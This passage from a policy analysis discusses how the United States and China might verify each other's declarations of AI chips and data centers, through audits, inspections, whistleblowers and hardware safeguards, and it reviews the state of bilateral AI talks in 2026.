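Newer methods of training across sites need less bandwidth, which reduces the safety margin of a bandwidth limit. If each of the 125 chips in one of the invented center's groups produced 1,000 tokens a second, the group would send out about 4 megabits of text per second. The trillion-parameter training run in the previous section needs 23 gigabits per second at each site. Compression as strong as that used for Covenant-72B would reduce this to about 160 megabits per second, if it worked equally well for the larger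 model. A limit could still separate text generation from training, but it would have to be strict.

### Whether state control helps or hurts

Beijing could probably produce a first declaration quickly, because it owns the telecom operators, local governments own many smaller centers, and companies must by law answer official surveys. Beijing's monitoring platforms would supply some of the data but probably miss many of the internet companies' chips. The state could therefore list its own chips sooner than those of China's most experienced model developers.

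State ownership would also make it clearer who was responsible for a violation. To help outsiders tell whether a company that broke the rules had its government's backing, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory and treating silence as a possible sign of complicity. As Beijing's monitoring improves, officials would find it harder to say they hadn't noticed a large training run.

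The main objection is that one authority would control all the records. At a China Mobile center, the state owns the operator, keeps the register, runs the electricity grid and signs the declaration. If a foreign auditor compared the operator's inventory with MIIT's register and the power bills, all three might match because officials had altered them together. The comparison would catch careless mistakes but not an organized deception. Private ownership adds only some protection, since Beijing could also order a private company to cooperate.

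Auditors could get around this with data that the Chinese government doesn't control, such as satellite images, Nvidia's sales records and other countries' customs figures. The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade data shows that such comparisons can work. They work well for finding large new buildings and imported chips but poorly for finding Chinese-made chips in an existing data center, which is what a careful violator would use.

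Whistleblowers could reveal what the records leave out. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. But a state could use a smaller, carefully vetted team, and AI is taking over some of the engineers' work. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and verifiers, along with anonymous reports and rewards. Beijing would have to permit those meetings, and an employee of a state-owned company who reported a violation would be accusing their own government.

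Physical inspection best answers the objection because it checks the chips instead of the paperwork. Even inspections limited to agreed areas would be useful if inspectors could choose racks at random and measure the power going to the closed areas. State control would help China write a declaration faster, but other governments would have little reason to trust the declaration without such inspections.

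### What the United States would have to declare

China would probably not open its sites to inspectors unless the United States did the same. The US government has no national total of computing power to start from, and it would need the legal power to make private companies list their chips and admit inspectors. American companies would also have more to declare, because the United States has several times as much AI computing power as China.

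Those companies would object most strongly to revealing their models and code to a Chinese competitor. Baker and colleagues suggest checking this material on a separate cluster that both sides guard. The verifying country would supply and secure the computers, and the inspected country would control what information leaves the room, perhaps only a "pass" or "fail". Inspectors could have escorts, as they do in nuclear arms control.

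Each country would also suspect the other's equipment. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a security device with two processors, one from each bloc. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Alternatively, each bloc could build the tamper-resistant cases for the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie also recommend an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centers.

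A two-country agreement would miss the large numbers of chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Malaysia and other host countries would have to join, or the two governments would have to declare what their companies use overseas.

The United States could offer China better access to chips in return. Baker and colleagues argue that governments could replace some countrywide bans with narrower rules if they could verify how buyers use exported chips. That would also encourage Chinese companies to declare chips they now have reason to hide.

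### Where the US-China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments have not publicly discussed anything like this. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation in May 2026 and agreed to start a dialogue, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Because trade negotiators coordinated the dialogue, analysts at Fudan University expected it to focus on export controls and the governance of models. But the talks left out chip export controls that September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

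At the White House summit on 24 September, the leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The AI passages in both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mention "risks and benefits" but not computing capacity, data centers or inspections. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

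Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He didn't mention declarations of compute. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails". Bessent said afterward that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this promise would work, and it would be even harder to check than a list of chips.

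China publicly supports international AI rules more than the Trump administration does. At Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China supported discussing an international AI institution at the United Nations and asked countries to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI products and services. These positions don't show whether Beijing would let foreign inspectors into a data center.

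Asia Times (2026) described a widespread view in China that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. The United States did tighten its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, which gave Chinese owners of restricted chips another reason to leave those chips off any list.
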